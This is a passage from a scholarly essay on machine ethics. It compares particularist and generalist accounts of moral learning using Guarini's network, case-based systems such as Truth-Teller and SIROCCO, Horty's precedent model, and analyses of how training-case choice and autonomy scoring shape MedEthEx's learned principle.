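*Extreme holism* holds that a feature can count for or against an action in a particular case but has no usual direction. Guarini argues that this view also leaves a learner with nothing to carry over to new cases. If killing counted against an action in one case, that would be no guide to the next, so the learner would have to store every case separately. He says a learner that does carry something over is treating features as having usual directions.

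This argument overlooks that a learner can carry over a pattern in which a feature has no usual direction. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses a fictional welfare benefit that helps people visit a spouse in hospital. Applicants must live less than 50 miles away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance counts equally often for and against a claim, but someone who knows the condition can still apply it to a new distance. Learning from cases requires some pattern, but the pattern can lie in how features combine.

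Dancy's own view is *moderate holism*, which allows a feature to have a default direction that the context can cancel or reverse. He proposes that a feature's behaviour needs explaining only when it departs from its default. Guarini objects with three versions of a story in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping everyone else inside. To escape, the others must kill him in one version, gravely wound him in another, and only ask him to make a little effort in the last.

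Morally, killing the man is more like wounding him than like asking him to move. This makes sense if killing still counts against the action, even when saving everyone outweighs it. If saving everyone reduced the force of killing to zero, nothing would count against killing him, just as nothing counts against asking him to move. But Guarini says colleagues often ask him to explain why killing keeps its force in such a case. So a feature's default behaviour sometimes needs explaining too, and Dancy's test does not reliably identify defaults.

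The example supports Ross's view that duties still count when something overrides them. It is a weaker objection to moderate holism, since Dancy can agree that killing keeps its default direction in the cave and still hold that other features change direction elsewhere. The network's reported results don't settle this either, because they don't test whether any of the 14 motives and consequences changes direction, and the vocabulary has no obvious counterpart to Dancy's funny remark. A network with hidden units can represent such reversals, so a richer set of cases could test for them.

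### Enablers, amplifiers and surveyable lists

Guarini thinks much of what Dancy wants is compatible with contributory standards. On the strong reading of such a standard, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, as when a program gives each duty one weight. Guarini adopts the weak reading, which fixes only the direction. Four kinds of condition can then affect what a feature contributes.

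- *Enablers* and *disablers* (the defeaters in the example of the funny remark) determine whether a feature counts at all. Breaking a promise, for instance, counts against someone only if they were able to keep it.
- An *amplifier*, or intensifier, makes a feature count for more. Many people think that planning a killing in advance makes it worse.
- An *attenuator* makes a feature count for less. Acting in self-defence may reduce how much killing counts against an action, as well as being a reason in its own right.

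The same condition can be an amplifier in one setting and an attenuator in another. When bank robbers plan to kill the staff even if nobody resists, the planning makes the killing worse. Guarini suggests that planning in a defensive war may have the opposite effect, because it helps keep the killing within the laws of war.

These conditions could form very long lists. Guarini calls a list *surveyable* if people can use it as one or more premises when they reason about what to do. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had described a surveyable standard as one of limited length and complexity. He thinks a weak contributory standard can still hold even if the list of amplifiers and attenuators is unsurveyable, since the standard doesn't specify how much the feature counts. But if the list of enablers and disablers is too long to use, people can say only that the feature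 sometimes counts in a given direction and sometimes doesn't. There might still be a true description of when it counts, which he is willing to call a principle, but nobody could use it as a standard.

Philosophers often test which way a feature counts by imagining it in isolation. Dancy objects that this makes no sense, because whether promise-breaking counts at all depends on other facts, such as whether the person could have kept the promise. Guarini therefore changes the test by removing the other features that count for or against the action but keeping the enablers and disablers. This works only if no feature that contributes to the verdict also enables or disables another contributor, and he accepts this as a limit on what contributory standards can be.

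The limit may be quite restrictive. In Dancy's example of the funny remark, offensiveness is a contributor, because it counts against making the remark, and also a disabler, because it can stop the remark's funniness from counting in favour. Guarini's test would have to remove offensiveness as a contributor and keep it as a disabler.

Guarini also describes a possibility between generalism and particularism. Mathematical analysis of a network might show that features have strong tendencies to count in certain directions, and that no system could master the cases without such tendencies. But the list of exceptions might be too long for anyone to state usefully in words. Moral learning would then need generality, as generalists claim, but people could not express it in usable principles, as particularists claim. Guarini does not think this is true of his network, which is too simple. A program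 could apply a list too long for a person to use, so whether people can state the exceptions usefully matters more for human reasoning than for getting verdicts from a machine.

### What a network of 57 units can show

Guarini says that the Moral Case Classifier, with its 57 units, is not a plausible model of the brain. He defends such simple models because they are precise enough for people to criticise, while claims about how moral judgments "fit together" are often too vague. He adds that if people can only be obliged to reason in ways they are able to, evidence about how reasoning can work is relevant to how they ought to reason. This is a reasonable defence of a model meant to test whether something is possible.

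The network shows that a learner can extend verdicts to new cases without being told a moral principle, so Dancy was right on that point. Guarini replies that contributory standards are implicit in the weights. But a standard that accurately describes what the network does need not be one the network uses, and a particularist may accept the description and still deny that moral judgment depends on principles. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that no such description exists.

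It shows much less about people. A person who judges a real event has to notice what is happening before classifying it, whereas the network receives its 18 phrases ready-made. Guarini compares "Jack rapes Jill" with "Huey enslaves Dewey". The two descriptions share no phrase, so nothing in them would lead his network to treat them as alike. Someone who has the concept of autonomy can see that both acts violate it, and someone who has just learned the concept may suddenly see old cases differently. Guarini could retrain the network on redescribed cases, but he doubts that slow retraining explains a sudden change. He suggests adding a separate system to work out whether autonomy is at stake, but admits that this is only a sketch. Models that learn from ordinary text do not need such a list of phrases.

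Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, say that learning systems in general need people to label the data consistently and describe the right properties in a form the machine can process, and that the machine may still learn the wrong rules. A good score on new cases doesn't rule this out. In a 1993 study that Steging and colleagues set out to replicate, Trevor Bench-Capon trained networks on the fictional hospital benefit, which has six conditions. The networks scored above 98% but failed to learn two of the conditions properly. Ineligible applicants in the data failed about four conditions on average, so a program that checked only four of the six could classify 98.95% of applicants correctly.

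Steging and colleagues therefore test one condition at a time, using applicants who satisfy all the others. Guarini similarly tests a single feature by replacing the action with a meaningless phrase. But the designers of the benefit knew what to test for because they knew its six conditions, whereas in ethics people disagree about what the conditions are.

Later researchers proposed evolving populations of neural networks to have something like virtues. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) objects that the proposal leaves out crucial details and that it is still unclear how to apply the method beyond classification tasks like Guarini's.

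A neural network can also help people find principles. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a network that predicted human moral judgments better than a simpler, interpretable model. The researchers looked for the problems on which the network did better, worked out what those problems had in common, and added six new principles to the simpler model. This raised the simpler model's accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's. Giving the network the new categories improved its predictions when it had little data but made no difference when it had plenty, so it had apparently formed similar categories by itself.

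## Can a machine reason from past cases without forming a rule?

After training, MedEthEx relies on its clauses and Guarini's network on its weights, so neither needs the training cases any more. *Case-based reasoning* programs keep the cases and compare each new one with them. Nobody has to extract a principle first, and the program can show its user the earlier cases it used to reach its answer.

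People reasoned like this long before computers. *Casuistry* is the practice of settling a moral problem by comparing it with *paradigm cases*, in which the right answer is clear. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) summarises a procedure that the ethicist Carson Strong proposed in 1988. The reasoner lists the principles and duties that bear on the problem, the possible actions, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each action, the reasoner finds a paradigm case in which it would be justified, along with the principle that justifies it, and then judges which paradigm the problem resembles most. This kind of casuistry uses principles, but when they conflict, the reasoner chooses between them by how closely the problem resembles each paradigm, not by a rule.

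Earlier decisions, or *precedents*, limit what a later court in England or the United States may decide, but the later court can *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases.

### Two dilemmas about telling the truth

McLaren and Ashley's program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit.

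The program receives each case as a network of facts rather than as a story. The network records who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, how these people are related, what the truth-teller could do, and the reasons for each action. There are about 80 kinds of relationship. Every reason falls under one of four general types: fairness, veracity, producing benefit, or avoiding harm.

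Truth-Teller first matches the reasons in the two cases. In Victor's case, his client has a right to know about his inexperience. In Terry's, the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. The program pairs these reasons because both concern fairness. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case. Next, the program grades the reasons, rating fairness stronger for Victor because clients place a lot of trust in their lawyers. It then selects the points worth arguing and writes them up, in this example arguing both ways. Victor has the stronger duty of trust, but Terry's reasons for honesty are all unselfish, whereas Victor might be honest partly to win goodwill. When the second case is instead one in which a murderer asks Josh for an intended victim's address, the program reports that the stakes are too different for a useful comparison.

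Five ethicists graded 20 of these texts, on randomly selected pairs of cases, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context on a scale from 1 to 10. Two texts by people, mixed in with the others, averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, though two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison. Several of the ethicists complained that the program's texts included no "what if?" questions.

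Truth-Teller supplies the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires, but not a decision about what Victor should do. Even the comparison depends on a general standard. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Taken literally, this means two reasons can each be stronger than the other, when one has more critical consequences and the other involves more trust.

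### Principles defined by their applications

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, works with real decisions. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has published opinions on engineers' dilemmas since 1958. NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020) puts the total at more than 600 cases. The board cites principles from a code of ethics, but the principles are too abstract for anyone to deduce a verdict from them.

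McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that the board's opinions nevertheless define the principles *extensionally*, that is, by their instances. Suppose the board has several times cited the duty to protect the public when an engineer found a dangerous fault and the client demanded silence. A program can then suggest that principle in a similar case, even though nobody has written down what protecting the public involves.

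SIROCCO represents each case as a chronology of facts in a restricted language, with links from the facts to the principles and past cases that the board cited. For a new case, it retrieves similar candidates from the archive, compares their structure with the new case's, and suggests principles and past cases that may be relevant. It predicted these better than a version of itself without the links between principles and facts, and better than a program that searched the full text. It sometimes did better when it reported that it had no useful suggestions, and it has three rules for recognising when to do this.

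Describing hundreds of cases in a special language takes a lot of work, so *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) uses a language model to do it. The system, ProEthica, breaks the board's cases into nine components, including roles, principles and actions. Users can then look for precedents that share a principle but differ in the action taken, and see which components make two cases similar. In a test on 119 cases, these methods found the precedents that the board had cited at three to eight times the rate of random selection. This can still be a low rate, since few of the cases in an archive are relevant to any one dilemma. If random selection found 2% of the cited precedents, for instance, eight times that would be 16%.

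Both systems leave the verdict to people. An engineer can read the precedents and notice a difference the program missed, so the system can be useful even when its similarity measure is crude. When a machine has to act alone, there is no person to notice what it missed.

### Separate cases or merged ones?

*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) describes a program that does reach a decision. It extends MoralDM (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), which combined explicit moral rules with comparison to solved cases. Blass and Forbus wanted to know whether the program would do better with its cases kept separate or merged into generalisations.

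Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas from a psychology experiment, arranged in four confusing pairs. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, and in the second, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb. Most participants accepted the first action but not the second, and Blass and Forbus treated the majority's answer as correct. The answers fit the *principle of double effect*, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing greater harm but not as the means of preventing it.

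Such pairs are hard for a program that looks for similar cases, because the story most like each bomb case is the other bomb case, which has the opposite verdict. The program first quickly compares content to retrieve up to three stored cases. It then aligns each with the new case in detail, matching people, actions and consequences by how they relate to one another, and transfers the decision from the best match. To form a generalisation, it merges similar cases and records how often each fact occurs. Later comparisons ignore rare facts, such as the bomb or the runaway trolley, but keep the relation between the harm and the rescue.

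Blass and Forbus tested each dilemma with every possible selection of the other seven as training cases. With up to four training cases, it made no significant difference whether the program used separate cases, generalisations or both. With five to seven, generalisations alone worked better than separate cases or both together. They worked exactly as well as comparing the dilemma with every stored case, which would be far too slow for a memory as large as a person's. The program had to search again in 25% of trials with generalisations and 35% with separate cases.

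Blass and Forbus accept that eight dilemmas about a single principle are a very small test. They say the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. It was not given the general statement, but it had a lot of help. Before any comparison, hand-written rules worked out whether an action would violate a value such as "it is wrong to kill" and whether it would use harm as a means. Each training case came with a justification in the form "since these conditions hold, this choice is right", which gave the program one instance of the principle. The program also rejected any match that implied something false about the new case, so it could reject the other bomb case because only one of the two uses harm as a means. This check ensured that it gave either the right answer or none.

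Blass and Forbus call the generalisations "pseudo-rules" because they work like rules without anyone having to turn them into "if-then" form. So the program did best in this experiment when it came closest to forming a rule.

### Precedents that rank reasons

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model*, developed for law, gives a more exact account of how one decision can bind another. It represents cases by their *factors*, features that each favour one side. A precedent consists of the factors present, the decision, and the reason for that decision, which is one or more of the factors that favour the winning side.

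The decision ranks the stated reason, *R*, above the set of all the losing side's factors, *L*, and above every part of *L*. It also ranks any larger set of factors favoring the winning side that contains *R* above *L* and its parts. If the precedents are consistent with each other, a later decision is permissible when its ranking does not reverse any of theirs.

Suppose a hospital committee decides when a therapist may repeat something a patient said in confidence. Two factors favour telling: somebody else is in danger, and the patient is a child. Two favour secrecy: the patient asked the therapist not to tell, and would stop treatment if the therapist told anyone.

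| Case | For telling | For secrecy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | Danger | Request | Tell, because of the danger |
| Precedent 2 | Child | Treatment | Keep the secret, because of the treatment |
| New case | Danger, child | Request, treatment | Not yet decided |

In precedent 1, danger outranks the request, and in precedent 2, treatment outranks the patient's being a child. The committee can decide the new case either way. If it tells because of the danger, it ranks danger above the request and the treatment together. If it keeps the secret because of the treatment, it ranks treatment above danger and childhood together. Neither ranking reverses a precedent. But the committee cannot tell merely because the patient is a child, since that would rank childhood above treatment, contrary to precedent 2. Nor can it keep the secret merely because the patient asked, since that would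 rank the request above danger, contrary to precedent 1.

If this patient would continue treatment whatever happened, only the request favours secrecy. The request cannot outrank danger, so precedent 1 requires the committee to tell. If the patient would give up treatment but nobody else is in danger, only childhood favours telling, and precedent 2 requires the committee to keep the secret.

In these examples, each forced case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. A precedent can also apply to weaker cases if the committee's stated reason covers them. If the patient in precedent 1 had also been a child, but the committee had cited only the danger, its decision would bind later committees in cases about adults too, because the committee would have judged that the danger was enough by itself.

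No rule has appeared so far, but one is easy to add. Precedent 1 could have created the rule "tell if somebody else is in danger". If the committee keeps the secret in the new case, it narrows the rule by adding "unless the patient would give up treatment", and the narrowed rule still gives the right result in precedent 1. Many legal theorists describe precedent this way, as rules that later courts may narrow only if the earlier decisions still follow. Horty proves that this account and the reason model permit exactly the same decisions, so the committee has the same options whether it follows rules with a growing list of exceptions or only ranks reasons. Horty still prefers the reason model, partly because it explains more clearly how precedents constrain later courts.

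### Machine norms built case by case

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty brought the model into machine ethics in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), with a robot childminder as one possible application. Parents would decide cases as they came up instead of writing a complete set of household rules, and each decision would settle a little more of what the robot should do. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, presents the model as a possible middle way between norms people write by hand and norms machines learn from data, neither of which is both scalable and transparent.

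Unlike MedEthEx, which generalises beyond its training cases, the reason model leaves a decision open when the precedents don't settle it. The robot can then refer the case to a person with the authority to decide. This is safer than guessing, but early on nearly every case will be open, and a new factor can reopen cases that had seemed settled.

Real collections of precedents also contain conflicts. For example, two parents may rank the same reasons in opposite ways. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalises the model to give sensible guidance despite such conflicts. In GenEth, such a conflict would count as a sign of a mistaken verdict or a missing feature. Both are worth checking for before accepting the conflict as permanent.

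It also takes judgment to decide whether a factor such as "somebody else is in danger" is present, for example when someone makes an angry remark about a neighbour. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, argue that precedents can constrain this sort of judgment too. In their version, basic factors support intermediate ones, which bear on the main issue. One decision might establish that a specific threat amounts to danger, and another that danger justifies telling. People still have to supply the basic factors. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, examines another version, in which factors can be present to different degrees, as duties are in MedEthEx.

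For language models, the cases can stay in ordinary language. In *Case Repositories* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues propose building a collection of judged cases to complement the written principles that some developers use. They start with questions people might ask an AI system in a particular field, such as law. Experts identify the factors that answers should depend on, a language model generates cases that vary those factors, and members of the public judge the results. A system could then treat the judged cases as precedents. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested a similar idea in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). For four of the five groups they studied, decisions based on a group's precedents matched its judgments better than decisions based on written guidelines.

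This avoids a fixed vocabulary, but it makes the comparison harder to inspect. With Truth-Teller, anyone can look up why two reasons matched. A language model that answers after reading three precedents may have relied on a resemblance that nobody intended, and its explanation may not mention that resemblance. Feng and colleagues' proposal keeps a version of the factor list, because experts still have to say which dimensions matter.

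### Does similarity do the work of a principle?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni point out in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that an inference can go from old cases to new ones without a rule in between. They discuss *transduction*, an idea from statistical learning theory in which a learner infers verdicts only for the particular new cases it is given. An ordinary learner instead infers a generalisation and applies it to whatever comes later. Transduction can be more accurate because the way the new cases cluster is informative.

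Suppose cases differ only in how serious it would be for a patient to go without treatment, rated from 0 to 10. The verdict at 0 is to accept a refusal, and at 10 it is to try again to persuade the patient. A new case at 6 is nearer to 10, which suggests trying again. But suppose five other undecided cases lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and none lies between 6 and 10. A transductive learner may put the boundary in the wide gap above 6 and accept the refusal.

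Harman had earlier connected transduction with particularism, and transduction shows that someone can reasonably reach a moral verdict without first accepting a general principle. But if an ethical adviser used transduction, its answer on whether the doctor should argue with the patient at 6 would depend on which other patients happened to be waiting for a decision, and that seems morally irrelevant.

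A program that copies the verdict of the most similar stored case avoids this problem and appears to work without rules, but that appearance is mostly misleading. The earlier pair of training cases had a clear-headed patient at slight risk (accept the refusal) and a confused patient who may die (try again). A clear-headed patient who may die differs from each in one feature. If the similarity measure gives more weight to understanding, the first case is nearer and the program accepts the refusal. If it gives more weight to harm, the second is nearer and the program tries again.

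The weights therefore settle the same question that a rule would. Once the stored cases and the similarity measure are fixed, they determine a verdict for every possible description, whether or not anyone has written down the principle. Guarini's network learned from the cases' verdicts which cases were alike, although its inductive bias shaped the result. A designer who sets the weights by hand is instead choosing between moral views, and may not notice, because "how similar are these cases?" sounds less like a moral question than "does autonomy outweigh life?".

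The reason model needs no such measure. It compares lists of factors and leaves the decision open when they don't settle it. But saying that danger favours telling and a request favours secrecy states two contributory standards. As in Ross's theory, someone lists the considerations in advance, and judgments about particular cases gradually establish which ones prevail. The model improves on Ross's theory by making each judgment count towards the next.

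It also requires every factor to favour the same side in every case, which Dancy would reject. Like GenEth, it could handle the speechwriter's two jokes only after someone split funniness into separate factors.

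## How much is settled by the choice and description of the training cases?

MedEthEx learned from four cases and then gave the right verdict in the other fourteen. The program may have found the principle, or whoever picked the four cases may have already built it into them. One way to find out is to keep the program the same and change the cases. The recalculations below, which are not from Anderson and colleagues, apply the team's procedure by hand, including its preference for few, loose limits.

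### Leaving out one case

Training case 4 was the patient with a growth on the face who refused surgery out of depression. Without it, the program has three positive examples, (−4, −4, 3), (0, −2, 2) and (2, 2, −2), and their mirror images. As before, the numbers are the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Clauses 1 and 3 come out unchanged. Clause 2 had a limit on beneficence only because it had to exclude (0, −4, 2), the mirror image of case 4, so that limit disappears. An action is now preferable if its differentials meet any of these conditions:

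- autonomy at least 3
- nonmaleficence at least −1 and autonomy at least −1
- nonmaleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least −2

Accepting the refusal of surgery has the differentials (0, −4, 2), which meet the middle condition. Trying again has (0, 4, −2), which meet none of the conditions. The verdict in the patient's case changes from "try again" to "accept".

The other 17 verdicts stay the same, but the principle no longer includes beneficence. A doctor may now argue with a confused patient to prevent a slight harm, but not to restore someone's career and social life. Nothing would alert the user to this, because the rule fits its training cases perfectly, it gives one definite answer in all 18 cases, and every verdict used in training was correct.

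Leaving out each of the other cases in turn does more damage:

| Case left out | Correct verdicts out of 18 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | 11 | A fully autonomous refusal counts for no more than any other |
| 2. Virus | 14 | The doctor argues with the virus patient, and the rule recommends both actions in three other cases |
| 3. Chemotherapy | 14 | Harm no longer matters |
| 4. Facial growth | 1 fewer than before, so 17 | Benefit no longer matters |

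Any learner may do worse if it loses a quarter of its data. More notably, the program learns something from each of the four cases that it would not have learned from the other three.

### Three clear cases

Suppose someone less skilled picks only cases that seem beyond dispute. They keep the antibiotic case, with the differentials (−4, −4, 3). In the second case, a confused patient refuses a treatment that would make no difference, and the doctor should accept, which gives (0, 0, 2). In the third, a confused patient refuses a treatment that would save their life and greatly improve it, and the doctor should try again, which gives (4, 4, −2).

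The clause for (0, 0, 2) has to exclude (−4, −4, 2), and a limit of −3 on either harm or benefit will do that. The clause for (4, 4, −2) has to exclude (0, 0, −2), and a limit of 1 on either will do. If the program limits harm in both clauses, an action is preferable when it meets any of these conditions:

- autonomy at least 3
- nonmaleficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- nonmaleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least −2

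For the chemotherapy patient from the original case 3, the rules recommend both trying again and accepting. Trying again has the values (2, 2, −2), which meet the last condition, and accepting has (−2, −2, 2), which meet the middle one. The rules still recommend both actions if the program limits benefit instead of harm in either clause.

The program makes each clause as general as the negative examples allow. Because the clear cases lie at opposite ends of the scale, the clauses can overlap in the middle, where a doctor would want advice. To prevent this overlap, someone has to supply cases close to the boundary between "accept" and "try again".

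It is possible to say exactly which ones. Assume only that more harm or benefit at stake never weakens the case for trying again, and that full autonomy never strengthens it. Four cases then settle all 18:

- a fully autonomous refusal with severe harm and a large benefit at stake (accept)
- a refusal that is not fully autonomous, with some benefit and no harm at stake (accept)
- the same with a large benefit and no harm (try again)
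- the same with some harm and no benefit (try again)

Of the 3,060 ways to choose four cases out of 18, only this one settles everything on that assumption alone. MedEthEx's cases 1, 2 and 4 are the first three on the list, and its case 3 differs from the fourth by one step of beneficence. Such a close match is very unlikely to be luck. The team, which had an ethicist and a standard book on such refusals, chose cases as a good teacher would.

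This conflicts somewhat with the usual advice about moral data. Rawls wanted verdicts the judges felt certain about, and the Andersons want cases on which ethicists agree. Both filters favour clear cases. On a scale as coarse as MedEthEx's, a case can be clear and still be next to the boundary, as the facial growth case is. On a finer scale, neighbouring cases would look more alike, and people would probably be less sure which side of the boundary each was on.

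### What a good teacher knows

Computer scientists have studied how far a well-informed teacher can reduce the number of cases a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. This could be the level of harm above which a doctor should challenge a confused refusal. With *n* random cases, the average gap between neighbours is 1/*n*, so finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 cases. A learner that chooses its own cases needs about 10, because it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval and halve it each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two cases, one just below it and one just above.

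Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message, in which the teacher encodes the target in a set of examples and the learning program decodes it. If MedEthEx works this way, the principle came from the ethicist, and the program only translated it into clauses.

That seems too harsh. The comparison allows for a teacher who knows how the finished model should behave but cannot state the rule. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to extract certain information from web pages and can point to excellent examples of it, but could not write the program that finds it. An ethicist may be in the same position. After judging that the virus patient has too little to gain, an ethicist might naturally wonder what the verdict would be if the gain were much larger. That question leads to a case like the facial growth, and asking it doesn't require knowing that the beneficence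 limit should be 3. In that case, the program made a real contribution by turning such verdicts into a rule, but the ethicist still needed a good sense of where verdicts change.

What a learner concludes from the training cases also depends on its learning method. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = 2*x*, and the learner uses ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimates towards zero. With one common setting, a learner given the single true point (1, 2) estimates a slope of 1. To teach it the correct slope of 2, the teacher has to supply the false point (1, 4). An honest teacher of ethics cannot give false verdicts to correct for the program's inductive bias, so they have to choose different cases instead.

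The same mathematics describes how someone could sabotage a learner through its training data. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an attacker sends a spam filter specially designed emails until it lets certain spam through. An attacker might be able to sabotage a moral learner without using false verdicts, by leaving out cases. Dropping the facial-growth case removed a duty from MedEthEx, and checking the remaining verdicts one by one would not have revealed the loss.

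### Goodman's riddle

A finite number of cases always fits many rules, so even a perfect teacher cannot single out one rule through cases alone. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined something as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

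Goodman points out that whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't disqualify it. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the two colours swapped, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman instead favours "green" because people have a long record of making predictions with it and none with "grue", a difference he calls *entrenchment*.

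A moral version is easy to make up. Suppose we call a refusal "firm" if it is fully autonomous and the patient entered hospital before 2040, or if it is not fully autonomous and the patient entered later. "Accept every firm refusal" fits all the fully autonomous refusals that doctors have accepted so far, but it would be a terrible rule for later patients, because it would tell doctors to accept refusals that are not fully autonomous. MedEthEx could never learn this rule because its inputs did not include the date of admission. They described harm, benefit and autonomy, which are among the most entrenched moral concepts.

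So the description of the cases settles much of the result, and for MedEthEx one can calculate how much. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign a verdict to each of the 18 cases, and the four training cases leave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. Scoring actions by duties already assumes a direction in which each duty counts, and only three of the remaining assignments are consistent with that assumption. The program's preference for limiting few duties picks one of the three.

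Changing the learning method can change the principle too. Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree built from GenEth's six driving cases gives a rule that is harder to read than GenEth's own and covers fewer new cases.

People have therefore made most of the moral assumptions before the program starts. Learning can still be useful, since every learner needs a bias and "more harm is worse" is a good one.

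### Is the refusal fully autonomous?

The largest of those assumptions is that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1. In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, that extra point decides whether the doctor should accept the refusal or try again.

Anderson and colleagues' criteria require sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from pressures, including irrational fears and "values that will likely change over time". Whoever fills in the form has to decide what is sufficient, which fears are irrational and which values will last. The drafter of "accept any refusal that is autonomous enough" faced the same difficulty.

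Medicine has a related and better-studied concept, decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make one's own medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that people use the term both descriptively, for a set of mental abilities, and normatively, for whether others ought to let the patient decide. It leaves open whether a decision made with capacity is also autonomous, and says that philosophical theories of autonomy tend to be so demanding that far too many decisions fail them. With a demanding theory, hardly any refusal would score +2, and doctors following MedEthEx's four clauses would argue with nearly every patient who refused treatment and had something serious to lose. With a lenient theory, doctors following the same clauses would accept nearly every refusal.

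The stakes of a decision can also affect the autonomy score. An English court held in 1992 that more serious decisions require greater capacity, and Buchanan and Brock, whose book supplied some of MedEthEx's verdicts, defend a similar view. Suppose a doctor applies that standard when judging whether a refusal is "fully autonomous". A patient with a fair grasp of the facts then scores +2 when refusing a cream for a rash and +1 when refusing a life-saving drug. Harm is therefore counted twice, once under its own heading and once under autonomy. This doctor will seldom find that the clause protecting every fully autonomous refusal applies when a life is at stake.

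The facial-growth case depends on a judgment of this kind. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, review the complaint that the traditional criteria (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice) neglect emotions and values. A depressed patient might meet all four. If the ethicist had therefore scored the refusal as fully autonomous but still wanted the doctor to try again, the mirror image of case 4 would have been (0, −4, 3). That is at least as good as case 1, (−4, −4, 3), on every duty, so any clause that covered case 1 would also cover it. The two verdicts are consistent only because somebody decided that depression makes a refusal less autonomous and long-standing religious belief does not. Most people would probably agree, but this is a moral and clinical judgment that the program receives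 as data.

Professionals do not always agree on such judgments. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, studied 195 people admitted to a Swiss hospital. Thirty-eight were unconscious or severely impaired. Among the rest, a senior psychiatrist judged that 14 could not consent to treatment. A standard questionnaire identified only 5 of the 14, and experienced clinicians identified 8. Full autonomy is a vaguer notion than capacity, so there is little reason to expect more agreement about it.

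Values seem to account for some of the variation. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* describes a survey of physicians about patients who preferred assisted suicide to chemotherapy. About 26% said that their own values influenced their judgment of a patient's capacity "rather much" or "very much". Almost 16% wanted to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was the best option before they would count the patient as competent. A program trained on cases described by these physicians would learn that autonomy predicts the verdict extremely well, but only because the physicians' verdict had determined whether they described the patient as autonomous.

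### The wording of the question

People may also describe the same thing differently depending on what they think the description is for. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with made-up rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content. One group saw images or texts and said which features each had, without being told about any rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if it had at least one of the features. Another group saw the rule and said directly whether each item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged every item.

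The factual questions produced more violations than the other method, though logically the two should agree. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were less likely to report the feature. The gap remained even when the people answering factual questions were told the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could count against somebody.

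The difference carried over to machine-learning models. Models trained on the factual answers found too many violations and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of their training labels had been corrupted.

MedEthEx seems vulnerable to a similar mismatch. The ethicist who scores a training case knows that "not fully autonomous" can justify putting pressure on a patient, but a busy user answering the program's questions may not. If the same effect occurs there, users will report impaired autonomy more often than the ethicist would have, and the program will recommend challenging patients' decisions too often. This is a guess, since refusing surgery is not much like breaking a dress code. But it suggests that the people who describe cases in training and in use should at least answer the same question, with the same understanding of what their answers will affect.

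### Adding cases and asking for them

One could reply that the first cases don't have to be right, because new ones can refine the clauses. The bad start with three clear cases shows how that might go. Suppose the program still limits harm whenever limiting either harm or benefit would work equally well.

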